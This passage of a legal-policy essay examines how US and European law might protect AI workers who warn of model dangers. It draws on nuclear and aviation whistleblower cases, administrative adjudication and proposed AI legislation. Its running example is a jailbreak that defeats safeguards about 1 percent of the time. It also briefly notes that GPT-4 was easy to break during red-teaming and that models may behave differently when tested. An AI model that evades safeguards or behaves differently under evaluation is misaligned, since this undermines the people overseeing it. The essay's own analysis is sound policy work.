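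In an earlier case, in 2014, the board upheld damages for a Continental pilot based on a psychiatrist's unchallenged testimony about the pilot's distress, according to The Employment Law Group's *Department of Labor Administrative Review Board Upholds Compensatory Damages Award*. The law does not require such evidence, but a dismissed AI tester who wants a large award may need one expert on the model and another on the effects of the dismissal.

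Morris later approved a settlement. Flying's *Delta Air Lines Settles With Pilot Who Raised Safety Concerns* reported that it was for $500,000, the same amount the board had cancelled.

### Overall v. Tennessee Valley Authority

Curtis Overall looked after the ice condenser at the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee. The condenser holds three million pounds of ice in 1,944 perforated baskets, each 48 feet tall. In an accident, steam passes through the ice and condenses, which stops pressure from building up and breaking the containment vessel. Sheet-metal screws hold the basket sections together. In April 1995 Overall found 171 screw heads and 32 whole screws in a tank that collected water from melted ice, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Final Decision and Order* (2001).

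Overall filed an internal problem report. He recommended laboratory tests, an inspection of randomly chosen baskets, and an evaluation by Westinghouse, which had supplied the screws. The plant was years behind schedule, and managers were pressing staff to close such reports so that the plant could load fuel on time.

The Tennessee Valley Authority's laboratory examined eight sets of screws for its report *Ice Condenser Basket Screws*, dated 2 June 1995. The report listed seven probable causes of failure, including cracks already in the screws on delivery. Twelve days later a metallurgical supervisor withdrew it. The revised version omitted all seven causes and a picture of cracks in unused screws.

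Westinghouse then used a statistical estimate to declare the condenser fit to operate. By Overall's account, Westinghouse assumed that screws had gone missing at random and concluded that the baskets would probably hold if at least ten of every twelve screws remained. It had not determined why the screws failed, and nobody had sent in a camera to see how many were left.

A rough calculation shows how much the assumption of randomness matters. Each basket had five rings of twelve screws, so the condenser had 9,720 rings and about 117,000 screws. If the 203 known failures were random, there would be only about a 1 percent chance that even one ring had lost three or more screws. If the failures all came from a faulty batch, installed together, in which one screw in ten broke, the batch would fill about 170 rings, and roughly 19 of them would have lost three or more screws. These figures are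 illustrative, not Westinghouse's, but they show that a judge doesn't need to know much about metals to ask whether anyone had checked the assumption.

The utility closed the problem report in August without an inspection and recorded the baskets as inaccessible. Overall testified that a camera could have reached them, and the judge believed this. The judge also found that a proper inspection could easily have shut the plant for six to twelve months, which gave the utility a motive to get rid of Overall. Two days after the laboratory report was withdrawn, managers had told Overall of a transfer to a unit for staff at risk of layoff. A supervisor dated that conversation a week later, but the judge accepted the date in Overall's diary notes. The utility laid Overall off in 1996.

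In March 1998, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the utility that its investigators had found insufficient evidence that the dismissal was retaliatory (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1998). Less than a month later, the judge, who had heard the witnesses, recommended a ruling for Overall. The review board adopted the judge's findings, with some changes, in 2001.

Later evidence supported Overall on the engineering. Because of the problems at Watts Bar, the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan inspected its own condenser in 1998 and found missing screws and some baskets too weak for the loads they were designed to bear. A second Nuclear Regulatory Commission inquiry largely confirmed Overall's account. Its investigators also concluded that a lead civil engineer at Watts Bar had put inaccurate information in a report to conceal a defect, according to a commission summary. They opened a supplementary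 investigation in 2000 to consider new information from the utility.

This later evidence suggests that the judge assessed the engineering well, though it can't prove that Overall's concern was reasonable in 1995, since only the evidence available then counts. However, the utility mainly argued that Overall had filed too late and that the report had not caused the layoff. The judge used the engineering to understand the utility's motive and did not have to decide a close dispute over whether a competent engineer could have been worried.

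### A generalist's limits

These judges specialise in retaliation, not AI, and many of their cases are about benefits for coal miners and dock workers. Morris could expose a gap in a psychiatrist's knowledge because he knew aviation's detailed medical regulations. A judge hearing an AI case has no comparable regulations to consult, and might not realise that a 1 percent jailbreak rate is alarming or that a model may behave differently during a test.

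Defenders can reply that judges learn what a case requires. Baskets of ice and faulty screws rarely come up in employment law, yet the judge in Overall's case saw that the utility had closed the file without the recommended inspection. A judge can also question an expert directly, as Morris did, and reopen a point that the lawyers explained badly, which jurors can seldom do.

This is a good reply when a company ignored an obvious check, but a weaker one when both sides have tested carefully and disagree about what the results mean. A judge may then be tempted to decide on motive alone. Nextgov's *A 2006 battery fire destroyed Boeing 787 supplier's facility* (2013) describes a claim against Securaplane, a supplier of battery equipment for the Boeing 787, in which a Labor Department judge ruled that the company had legitimate reasons to dismiss a worker, including "rude, and intimidating conduct".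 Such a ruling can be sound, but it gives other workers little guidance on which technical concerns are reasonable.

Congress could reduce the problem by assigning AI cases to a small group of judges and paying for a neutral technical adviser. The U.S. House of Representatives draft already provides for expert panels, but only to advise on licensing the organisations that audit AI developers. Having the panels also advise in whistleblower hearings would be a modest change.

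### Judges who work for the executive branch

A Labor Department judge belongs to the same executive branch that buys AI models, promotes the industry and may want a particular system released quickly. The Secretary of Labor appoints the review board's members and can review its decisions. Delta asked the Secretary to intervene in *Petitt* after losing a procedural appeal to the board. A tester who reports a danger in a model that the government plans to use might reasonably worry about these ties.

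Federal law allows the government to remove administrative law judges only for good cause, but that protection is now less secure. In February 2025 the Justice Department announced that it considered the judges' layers of job protection unconstitutional and would stop defending them. The Ninth Circuit had upheld them for Labor Department judges in 2021, but the Supreme Court has since been reconsidering how far Congress can protect other officials from removal by the president.

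If courts find the judges' protection against dismissal unconstitutional, they would probably strike down only that protection and let the hearings continue. The judges would then be easier to dismiss, making them even less independent. A worker's best safeguard may be the right to move the case to federal court after 180 days, but a worker who has already spent most of their money on the hearing may not be able to afford it.

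### SEC v. Jarkesy

A company may be able to challenge the whole procedure. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judge to impose civil penalties on a hedge fund manager for fraud. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law". The Court held that this right applied because the penalties were meant to punish and the claim closely resembled an ordinary fraud suit.

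An AI company could argue that a claim under S.1792 is similar. Workers in many states can sue in ordinary courts for a dismissal that violates public policy, and courts have traditionally awarded money for distress in such suits. S.1792 also doubles back pay, which looks partly punitive.

The worker could answer that Congress created this right, and that at common law employers could generally dismiss people for any reason. In 1937 the Supreme Court let a labour agency order reinstatement and back pay without a jury, and in 1977 it let another agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces. In *Jarkesy*, the Court distinguished the 1977 case but did not overrule it. This answer is strong for reinstatement and ordinary back pay, but much weaker for distress damages and double pay.

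The Supreme Court has not decided whether *Jarkesy* applies to retaliation claims, and the Labor Department has continued to decide them. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions* shows that the board ruled on another aviation case, *Jones v. Exclusive Jets*, six months after *Jarkesy*. But in July 2025 the Third Circuit ruled against the department in a case about Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm that the department had ordered to pay more than half a million dollars in penalties and back wages over its treatment of foreign seasonal workers. The court held that the claim belonged in federal court because it resembled a breach of contract. The decision does not bind courts in California, where most AI developers are, but the developers' lawyers will cite it.

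A worker who wins before an administrative law judge could therefore lose the award years later and have to start again with a jury. Moving to federal court avoids that risk, but only the worker can do it. Congress could probably fix the constitutional problem by letting either side move the case, but a rich company could then force every worker into federal court, which is more expensive. A better compromise would let the agency order only reinstatement and ordinary back pay, and send claims for double pay and distress to court.

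## Technical regulators and AI safety institutes as judges of the danger

A judge might not realise that a 1 percent jailbreak rate is alarming, but could leave that question to an agency whose staff would. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has engineers who inspect reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has specialists who certify aircraft. The nearest equivalents for AI are AI safety institutes, government bodies that test and study advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

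The main advantage of such a body is that it can test the system itself instead of relying on other people's arguments about it. Suppose again that the jailbreak in the running example worked in 5 of 500 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.3 percent. An institute with access to the model could make 20,000 attempts. If 200 of them worked, the plausible range would narrow to about 0.9 to 1.1 percent. The institute could also try the attack plans on a realistic, defended network, and it would know from testing other companies' models whether a 1 percent rate is unusual. A regulator with legal powers could then make the company fix the safeguards, whereas a court that rules for the worker two years later can only remedy the harm done to the worker.

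But these tests would show whether the model is dangerous, while the worker only has to show that it was reasonable to believe it was. The institute's value in a retaliation claim therefore depends on how the law uses its conclusion.

### Gate, evidence or separate inquiry

A legislature could protect a worker only if the institute agrees that there is a danger. It could instead treat the institute's finding as evidence, which the adjudicator weighs along with everything else. Or it could keep the institute out of the retaliation claim and ask it only to deal with the danger.

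With a gate, the company and the worker would get an expert answer without a trial, and a disgruntled employee could not easily pass off a grudge as a warning. In practice, though, a gate replaces the reasonable belief standard with something close to a requirement that the worker be right. Suppose the employee in the running example reports the danger and the institute needs four months to test the model. The company could dismiss the employee the day after the report, and nobody would know whether the dismissal was legal until the tests ended. If the institute then found the safeguards adequate, the employee would lose even though every result they had seen suggested otherwise.

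If employees were protected only when the institute confirmed the danger, an employee could even lose protection because their warning succeeded. The company might read the report, quietly strengthen the safeguards and give the institute the improved model, in which the institute would find no danger. These problems would remain even if the institute made no mistakes and faced no pressure.

It would be much fairer if a regulator's or institute's finding could only help the worker. A finding of danger would settle that the worker's belief was reasonable. After a finding of safety, or with no finding at all, the worker would still have to prove this in the usual way. The rule would protect an occasional lucky guess, but that seems a small drawback if it spares workers whose warnings were confirmed a long argument over whether they were reasonable.

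Treating an institute's finding as evidence avoids most of the harm of making it a requirement. Federal courts generally admit the findings of an official investigation in civil cases unless they appear untrustworthy. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), a case about the crash of a Navy training plane, the Supreme Court held that this includes the investigators' conclusions as well as the facts. A jury could therefore probably hear that an institute had found the model dangerous.

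The jury could also hear that the institute had found the system safe, and might give this too much weight. If the institute made 20,000 attempts and ran its own network tests, its conclusion is weak evidence of what a careful person would have concluded from 500 attempts and a rushed summary. The finding would be far more useful if the institute also reviewed the material the worker had and stated whether a competent tester could have read it as a serious warning.

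Companies may also cooperate less if an institute's findings can end up in court. In aviation, Congress barred both sides in a lawsuit for damages over an accident from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, partly because investigators need airlines and manufacturers to speak freely. The concern is even stronger for an AI safety institute that relies on voluntary access to models, because a company that dislikes the legal risk can stop sharing its models.

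### Nuclear power and aviation

US law mostly assigns the danger and the retaliation claim to separate agencies. An engineer like Curtis Overall, who reported broken screws at the Watts Bar nuclear plant, can take the safety problem to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the dismissal to the Labor Department. The Energy Reorganization Act allows 180 days to file the retaliation complaint, and the Labor Department must notify the commission when it receives one.

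The commission's staff then investigate the safety problem. They can inspect the equipment, demand records, order repairs and, if necessary, keep the reactor shut. The Labor Department decides whether the employer punished the engineer for the report and can order it to take the engineer back. The commission can fine an operator for retaliation, but it cannot order a remedy for the engineer.

The Act also protects the safety inquiry from the employment dispute. The commission may not delay action on a serious hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending. If the Labor Department finds no retaliation, the commission must ignore that finding when it decides whether the hazard exists, so an operator cannot cite a win in the employment case as evidence that the plant is safe. The Act does not bar the Labor Department's judges from considering what the commission's inspectors found.

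Overall's case shows why it helps to have two agencies whose conclusions do not bind each other. If the commission's first conclusion about the dismissal had been binding, Overall would have lost, and the commission's second inquiry would have come too late.

Aviation has a similar arrangement. When an airline worker files a complaint under section 42121(b), the Labor Department must notify the head of the FAA. The FAA can investigate whether the airline broke a safety rule and can fine it or ground its aircraft, while the Labor Department handles the worker's dismissal. The agencies can reach different results without either being wrong. For example, an FAA inspector might find that a repair met the rules, while the mechanic who questioned it wins the retaliation claim because the paperwork was missing at the time.

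The drawback is that the people who understand the danger may never speak to the person who decides the claim. A Labor Department judge can read an inspector's report if one exists, but neither the FAA nor the commission has to finish its work before the hearing or consider whether the worker's alarm was reasonable.

### The Office of Special Counsel

The U.S. Office of Special Counsel screens disclosures from federal employees, but their protection does not depend on its decision. Under the U.S. Code's *Provisions relating to disclosures of violations of law, gross mismanagement* (2023), the process begins with information that an employee "reasonably believes" shows lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Special Counsel then has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that it does, which is a harder test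 to pass.

If a disclosure meets the "substantial likelihood" standard, the Special Counsel must send it to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report back, normally within 60 days. The employee can comment on the report. The Special Counsel then checks whether the findings appear reasonable and sends everything to the president and the relevant committees of Congress. If the disclosure does not meet the standard, the Special Counsel can close it, but the employee is still protected from retaliation if their belief was reasonable.

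The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* shows how few disclosures pass the harder test.

| Fiscal year | New disclosures | Referred to agency heads | Agency reports sent to the president and Congress | Substantiated at least in part | Not substantiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 928 | 27 | 74 | 45 | 29 |
| 2023 | 1,237 | 19 | 70 | 44 | 26 |
| 2024 | 1,757 | 28 | 43 | 34 | 8 |
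| 2025 | 2,535 | 23 | 49 | 30 | 17 |

Over the four years, the office referred 97 of about 6,500 disclosures, or 1.5 percent. Many of the others may have been duplicates, outside its authority or too vague to investigate, so the employees who made them were not necessarily wrong. But if protection had depended on referral, nearly all the employees who made disclosures would have lost it. The number of disclosures almost tripled during this period, while the number of referrals hardly changed. The additional disclosures may have been weaker, or an office of about 123 people may be able to follow up only so many. If the second explanation is even partly right, protection that depended on referral by a small institute would become harder to get whenever more workers spoke up.

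Agencies confirmed at least part of the disclosure in about two thirds of the reports with a recorded result, a high rate given that each agency was investigating itself. In one case, employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration revealed that it had listed active mines in US Pacific territories as abandoned and so avoided mandatory inspections. The agency investigated and confirmed this. However, anyone can check whether a mine is operating. If CAISI passed the employee's warning in the running example back to the company, the company would judge whether its own safeguards were good enough, and an outsider reading its report would find it much harder to tell whether the answer was honest.

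The Special Counsel also investigates retaliation complaints. When it closes one, it must give the employee a written explanation, which under the U.S. Code nobody can use as evidence in a later case without the employee's consent. This rule is worth copying for AI because it would let workers ask an institute to assess their concern without giving the company a document to use against them.

### Differing Professional Opinions

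Technical regulators also face dissent from their own staff. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission employee who disagrees with the agency on a technical matter can file a Differing Professional Opinion. The employee describes the agency's position, explains what is wrong with it and says what could happen if nothing changes.

A senior manager then appoints a panel, usually of three people, including one from a list the employee suggests. The panel studies the documents, interviews the people involved and writes a report. The manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to the commission's top career official. The agency's policy forbids retaliation against employees who use the procedure, whether or not the panel agrees with them.

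In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed one of these opinions. He argued that the plant's owner had not shown that essential equipment could survive earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby, and that the reactors should shut down until it did. The panel disagreed because it thought earlier analysis of a larger fault already covered the shaking these faults could cause. Peck appealed and lost in September 2014, and the agency published the case file.

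Peck therefore received a reasoned answer from engineers who understood the question, which few whistleblowers get. But the panel decided only whether he was right, and an engineer with a reasonable argument can still lose such a review. The panel members and the manager all worked for the agency whose position was in dispute. An AI company could set up a similar procedure for its safety staff, and letting the employee choose an independent panel member would make it more credible. If a company did this, legislators should prevent it from treating a lost review as proof that the employee's belief was unreasonable.

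### Tamosaitis v. URS

Walter Tamosaitis took a technical warning to one federal body and a retaliation claim to another. He was an engineer at the Hanford site in Washington state, where the government made plutonium for weapons for more than forty years. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Tamosaitis v. URS Inc* (2014), Hanford stores 53 million gallons of high-level nuclear waste in underground tanks, and perhaps a million gallons have leaked. The Department of Energy is building a plant to mix the waste with molten glass to make it stable enough to store. Tamosaitis worked for a subcontractor, URS Energy & Construction, and Bechtel managed the construction.

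Tamosaitis led a study of 28 technical problems at the plant. By October 2009 the project had resolved all but one, how to keep the waste mixed in certain tanks. If heavy particles settle, plutonium and other fissile material can collect at the bottom and start a nuclear chain reaction. Settled solids can also trap hydrogen, which may explode. Engineers cannot easily correct a mistake later, because parts of the plant must run for forty years without maintenance.

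Tamosaitis wanted until September 2010 to solve the problem. Bechtel wanted to close it by June, and stood to lose a $6 million fee if it missed that deadline. Bechtel announced that the issue was closed. Tamosaitis objected, brought a list of fifty environmental and safety concerns to a meeting on 1 July, and emailed consultants, hoping they would oppose the decision. A Bechtel manager wrote to URS: "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today." The next day a URS manager took Tamosaitis's badge and phone and sent him off the site. URS kept him on the payroll but moved him to a basement office with nobody to supervise.

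On 16 July, Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board has technical staff and can hold hearings and take sworn testimony, but it can only make recommendations to the Energy Department. In that respect, it is more like an AI safety institute than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is. Two weeks later, Tamosaitis filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department.

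The board examined both the engineering and how the project treated people who raised problems. In December 2010, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's recommendation *Pulse Jet Mixing at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2010) challenged the department's approach to mixing. The inquiry into the treatment of staff ran from late July 2010 to May 2011, and the board interviewed 45 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 pages of documents. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011) concluded that managers discouraged technical dissent, especially if it threatened the schedule or budget, and that Tamosaitis's removal had sent other employees a strong message.

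The board gave examples unrelated to Tamosaitis. Safety calculations for the plant assumed that radioactive particles released into the air would fall to the ground at 1 centimetre per second. In July 2009 a Bechtel study put the true figure for Hanford at 0.1 to 0.3. At that speed, more particles would stay in the air and reach people outside the site. Two senior Energy Department officials testified that nobody had shared the study with them, and an outside consultant had to reach the same result a year later. According to another report, plutonium particles in the waste could be larger than the safety analysis assumed, which made a chain reaction harder to rule out. The project took no action on that report for about six months.

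The Energy Department's own safety office had looked at the same project and thought its formal procedures for raising concerns were generally effective. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board pointed out that managers had escorted employees to the office's interviews. An AI safety institute could easily make the same mistake if it let a company choose which engineers it met and who else was in the room.

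The board did not try to decide whether removing Tamosaitis was retaliation. It found that the project already knew about the technical problems he had raised and was tracking them. If the law had made his protection depend on the board's view, the company could have cited that finding to argue that he had revealed nothing new. That argument would have been weak, because the dispute was about whether the project could treat a known problem as solved.

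Later events strongly supported Tamosaitis on that point. In January 2014, more than three years after Bechtel had declared the mixing issue closed, the board's chairman told the Secretary of Energy that the safety problems "remain unresolved", including the risks of a chain reaction and of hydrogen explosions (Winokur, 2014).

The Labor Department had not decided Tamosaitis's retaliation claim after a year, so he took it to federal court, as the Energy Reorganization Act allows. URS conceded there that the law protected his warnings and that he had suffered retaliation for them. It argued only that Bechtel, not URS, was responsible. The trial judge agreed with URS and also denied Tamosaitis a jury trial.

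The Ninth Circuit reversed both rulings in November 2014. An employer that punishes a worker to please a customer, knowing that the customer wants retaliation, is liable as if the retaliation had been its own idea. That would matter at an AI company whose largest investor or cloud provider wanted a troublesome tester removed. But the court upheld the Energy Department's dismissal from the case because Tamosaitis had added it to his complaint less than a year before suing.

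The court found no right to a jury in the Act itself, but held that the Seventh Amendment gives both sides that right when a worker seeks money damages in federal court. It reasoned that the claim resembled an ordinary wrongful discharge suit and that damages for distress and lost reputation are a traditional legal remedy. This reasoning would help an AI company that relied on *Jarkesy* to challenge such awards by the Labor Department. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal courts in California, assumed but did not decide that the department could hear these claims without a jury.

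URS asked a larger panel of judges to review the decision, but the court refused in March 2015 (Fletcher, *Appeals Court Declines to Review Jury Trial Decision in Tamosaitis Case*, 2015). On 12 August, almost a year before the jury trial was due to begin, the case settled for $4.1 million (ExchangeMonitor, *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement*, 2015). The Los Angeles Times (2015) counted it among the largest known payments to a whistleblower in the nuclear clean-up programme. By then, Tamosaitis had lost his job after 44 years with the company. AECOM, which had bought URS, did not admit wrongdoing (Type Investigations, *Hanford Whistleblower Vindicated, Receives $4.1 Million Settlement*, 2015).

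URS conceded that the law protected Tamosaitis's warnings, so no judge or jury had to decide whether his belief was reasonable. The board's findings may have encouraged that concession, but the court did not say so in its opinion. If URS had disputed that the belief was reasonable, Tamosaitis could have tried to use the board's published conclusions as evidence. He would have had more trouble getting the testimony and documents behind them, which the board kept confidential.

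In 2016 Bechtel and AECOM agreed to pay $125 million to settle claims that they had charged the government for substandard work at the plant, the U.S. Department of Justice announced. Tamosaitis was one of three whistleblowers whose lawsuit led to the settlement, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon. The safety board can only make recommendations, and even a correct one can take years to produce results. The board closed its recommendation on safety culture only in July 2019, eight years after making it, ExchangeMonitor (2019) reported.

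### Reporting channels in Europe and California

The European Union has gone furthest in connecting workers with a technical body for AI. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models, opened a confidential channel for reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. The EU's Whistleblower Directive was not due to cover such reports until 2 August 2026, so for about eight months people who used the channel could not be sure of protection unless their report also concerned something the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

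The directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it. National courts and tribunals, not the AI Office, decide whether they did when hearing retaliation claims, so the EU has kept the same separation as US nuclear law. Ganz and Koch, who both advised on the channel, approve of the directive's deadlines, which give an authority seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give substantive feedback. They warn that without deadlines, workers tend to assume that nobody will act, and they call this assumption the main deterrent to reporting.

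The employee in the running example would have a better case in Europe than the American focus on lawbreaking might suggest. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks to the public. Releasing a model with safeguards that staff think are easy to bypass could breach the Act, so the employee could report the danger as a violation. The AI Office can also evaluate such a model directly, which would help it deal with the danger even if the employee's evidence was weak.

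California divides the work between offices that are not primarily technical. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. The law protects covered employees who report dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but not those who report to the Office of Emergency Services. An employee who reported to that office might therefore have to rely on section 1102.5, which protects only reports of lawbreaking. Legislators could fix this by extending SB 53's protection to reports made to the office.

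Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives AI disclosures, such as attorneys general and the Office of Emergency Services, to have technical AI expertise or ready access to it. Their proposal is sensible and does not require a new regulator. A prosecutor who receives the red-team report from the running example needs someone who can explain within days whether 5 successes in 500 attempts is an emergency. The expert would help the office respond to the danger, but the courts would still decide whether the employee deserved protection.

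### CAISI in the Great American AI Act draft

CAISI currently tests models under voluntary agreements and has no power to regulate companies. S.1792 protects outside reports only if they go to certain recipients, such as regulators, so a company could argue that a worker who warned CAISI had told the wrong agency. The Great American AI Act draft would make that argument much harder to defend, because CAISI would license auditors and write their rules. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI.

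A U.S. House of Representatives draft would require CAISI to set up, within 180 days, a confidential way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. Its definition of these incidents includes "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which could well cover safeguards that a simple jailbreak defeats. CAISI must review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from a member of the public. The draft has no separate category for workers, so CAISI would apparently not have to review an employee's warning. Congress could require it to review reports from people who work on the model, since there would be far fewer of these than reports from the public.

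CAISI would get much of its evidence from independent verification organisations, private auditors that it would license. Large developers would have to hire one to audit them about every six months. The auditor could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to tell CAISI within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The auditor would often know more about the model than anyone else outside the company.

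An auditor's favourable report would be a poor guide to whether a worker's concern was reasonable. The auditor has to assess whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the draft defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An unsafe model could therefore pass if it were useful enough. The worker may have been right about the danger and had no reason to weigh it against the benefits.

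The running example might not concern the auditor. The draft defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53, and the attacks the testers expected might not reach them. A cyberattack also counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the testers may have been thinking of criminals who direct the model themselves. An auditor could therefore truthfully find no catastrophic risk in a model that a reasonable person would call dangerous.

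The draft may also not protect a worker who speaks to the auditor. Section 113 protects reports to officials, Congress, supervisors and someone "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. An auditor hired by the company might fit that description, but the company could argue that it does not, because the draft requires auditors to be independent of the industry. Since auditors will need frank answers from staff, the drafters should add auditors to the list.

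If the company dismissed the employee anyway, the claim would go to the Labor Department, and the employee would not need a finding from CAISI or an auditor. Neither S.1792 nor SB 53 makes protection depend on a technical body's finding either. Section 113 separates retaliation claims from technical oversight more completely than aviation law does. It borrows the aviation procedure but changes the notification rule, so the Labor Department would notify the people named in the complaint but not the FAA. The section does not add CAISI in the FAA's place. CAISI might therefore never learn that a developer had dismissed someone for warning about a model CAISI was studying.

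Proposed confidentiality rules would also make it harder for a worker to use CAISI's knowledge as evidence. Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, CAISI could not publish information a developer had shared with it without the developer's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. Audit reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. These rules would encourage companies to be open with CAISI, but the company in the running example could know that CAISI shared the employee's worry while the employee could not prove it. Congress could allow CAISI, at the worker's request, to give the adjudicator a short confidential statement on whether the worker's evidence supported the concern.

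By the time a judge decides whether a warning about a frontier model was reasonable, CAISI, the agency that understood the model, might no longer exist. The draft's sections on CAISI, transparency and audits would all expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, but Section 113 has no expiry date and gives some workers six years or more to sue.

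## Independent experts consulted before a report is made

Judges, juries and regulators usually assess a worker's concern only after the worker has reported it, and often after the worker has been dismissed. An outside expert consulted beforehand could tell the employee in the running example whether 5 successes in 500 attempts is alarming, while the employee can still ask for another test or find a lawyer. If the expert thinks the concern is mistaken, the employee can drop it before anyone loses a job or an agency spends months on a false alarm.

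### From the open letter to a hotline

The signatories of the "right to warn" letter wanted AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". The full text is an appendix to *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), which Saunders, formerly on OpenAI's technical staff, gave to a Senate subcommittee that September. The signatories accepted that trade secrets needed protection and that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it before going public.

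The organisation they had in mind would receive concerns, but they did not ask for it to advise people who had not yet decided whether there was anything to report. Saunders also wanted a way for workers to get informal feedback from experts, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, proposed one in MIT Technology Review's *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (2024). Volunteers with relevant expertise would staff the hotline, which AI workers could call. A volunteer service would not have to wait for Congress, but many of the best-qualified volunteers would work for an AI company themselves.

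Testers who informally ask outsiders about a concern can be removed from the testing programme. In late 2022 Nathan Labenz was one of about two dozen outside red-teamers testing GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He found that the version meant to refuse harmful requests was trivially easy to break. He did not think GPT-4 could do irreversible damage, but its abilities had improved greatly while its safeguards seemed hardly to have improved, and he could not tell how worried to be. He asked friends in AI safety, and one suggested going to OpenAI's board. Soon after he did, OpenAI removed him from the programme for talking to outsiders.

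Labenz told this story on his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. He thinks he might have gone to the press without his friends' advice, which he now believes would have been a mistake. So the advice probably helped OpenAI, which then gave his asking for it as the reason for removing him.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, says the company accused him of leaking because he had sent a document on safety and security to three outside researchers for feedback. He says he had first removed what he considered sensitive.

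### How many workers are unsure

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) surveyed people who work at frontier AI companies. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Labenz in 2025 that about half of respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. One senior safety employee called this lack of confidence an extremely large barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower. If that pattern is real, the most knowledgeable staff may be the slowest to report concerns.

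The survey also asked whether the government would understand a concern and act on it. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that it would. Because the question combined understanding and acting, a worker who expected officials to understand a concern but do nothing would have given the same answer.

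AIWI sent a separate survey link to contacts at each company, collected no names, and later invited responses from the public. Neither Koch's interview nor the article gives the number of respondents. Koch also said that 55 percent did not know of a whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have, and that over 90 percent could not name a support organisation. Eleven respondents would be enough to produce all these figures, though there may have been many more. If eleven randomly chosen workers all distrusted the government, nearly a quarter of their colleagues could still plausibly trust it. The actual respondents were not randomly chosen, since people with worries are more likely to answer a whistleblowing charity's survey, and this charity offers a service for people who doubt their own judgement.

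The results are still a believable sign that such doubts exist. A second survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, should be more informative. It is open to staff at six companies and tries to catch impostors by including questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report on it.

Workers could ask someone inside the company instead, but some are afraid to. One respondent quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies* found it uncomfortable even to ask about the whistleblowing procedure. A former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had taken the training on the procedure.

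### How Third Opinion works

In December 2024, AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched a free service, Third Opinion. OAISIS (2024) presented it as a way for AI workers to get an outside expert's view without sharing confidential information. A worker submits a question without naming the company, using Tor, a network that hides who is connecting. AIWI suggests first rewriting the question with a language model on the worker's own computer to disguise the writing style.

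Staff then arrange an anonymous call to improve the question. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes a fictional employee, Tom, whose company does not publish its model evaluations. Tom first asks whether it should. After the call, he asks which factors should decide whether a lab publishes its evaluations, when it should not publish them, and what leading labs have done.

AIWI recruits experts for each question instead of keeping a standing panel, and the worker can suggest names. An expert cannot work for an organisation connected with the worker's, or have any other meaningful role there, so the worker has to say what type of organisation they work for. Experts must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. They may use the question in their own research if they don't reveal where it came from. The worker does not normally learn who the experts are, but can refuse to let anyone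 see the question without being named.

Staff pass the answers to the worker and relay any follow-up questions. If there is time, the experts can also do what *Launching Third Opinion* calls a Delphi round, in which experts typically answer separately, read each other's anonymous answers and then revise their own. The whole process can take several weeks. AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. It deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

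There are no public figures on how many workers have used Third Opinion or what they did with the answers. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that a comparable service, Psst.org, received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year. Psst.org tests concerns differently, by trying to match a worker's concern with those of colleagues at the same organisation. Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to frontier AI to see the gravest problems. A service for them could be valuable even with very few users, but outsiders can't judge its quality without some anonymised examples.

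### What a favourable opinion is worth

Suppose that before the employee in the running example reports anything, an expert tells them that a competent tester would delay the release over such a result. If the company then dismisses the employee, the opinion helps to show that the employee's belief was reasonable, because it is part of what they knew at the time. A jury should be able to hear it for that purpose, like the colleague's message about the grid.

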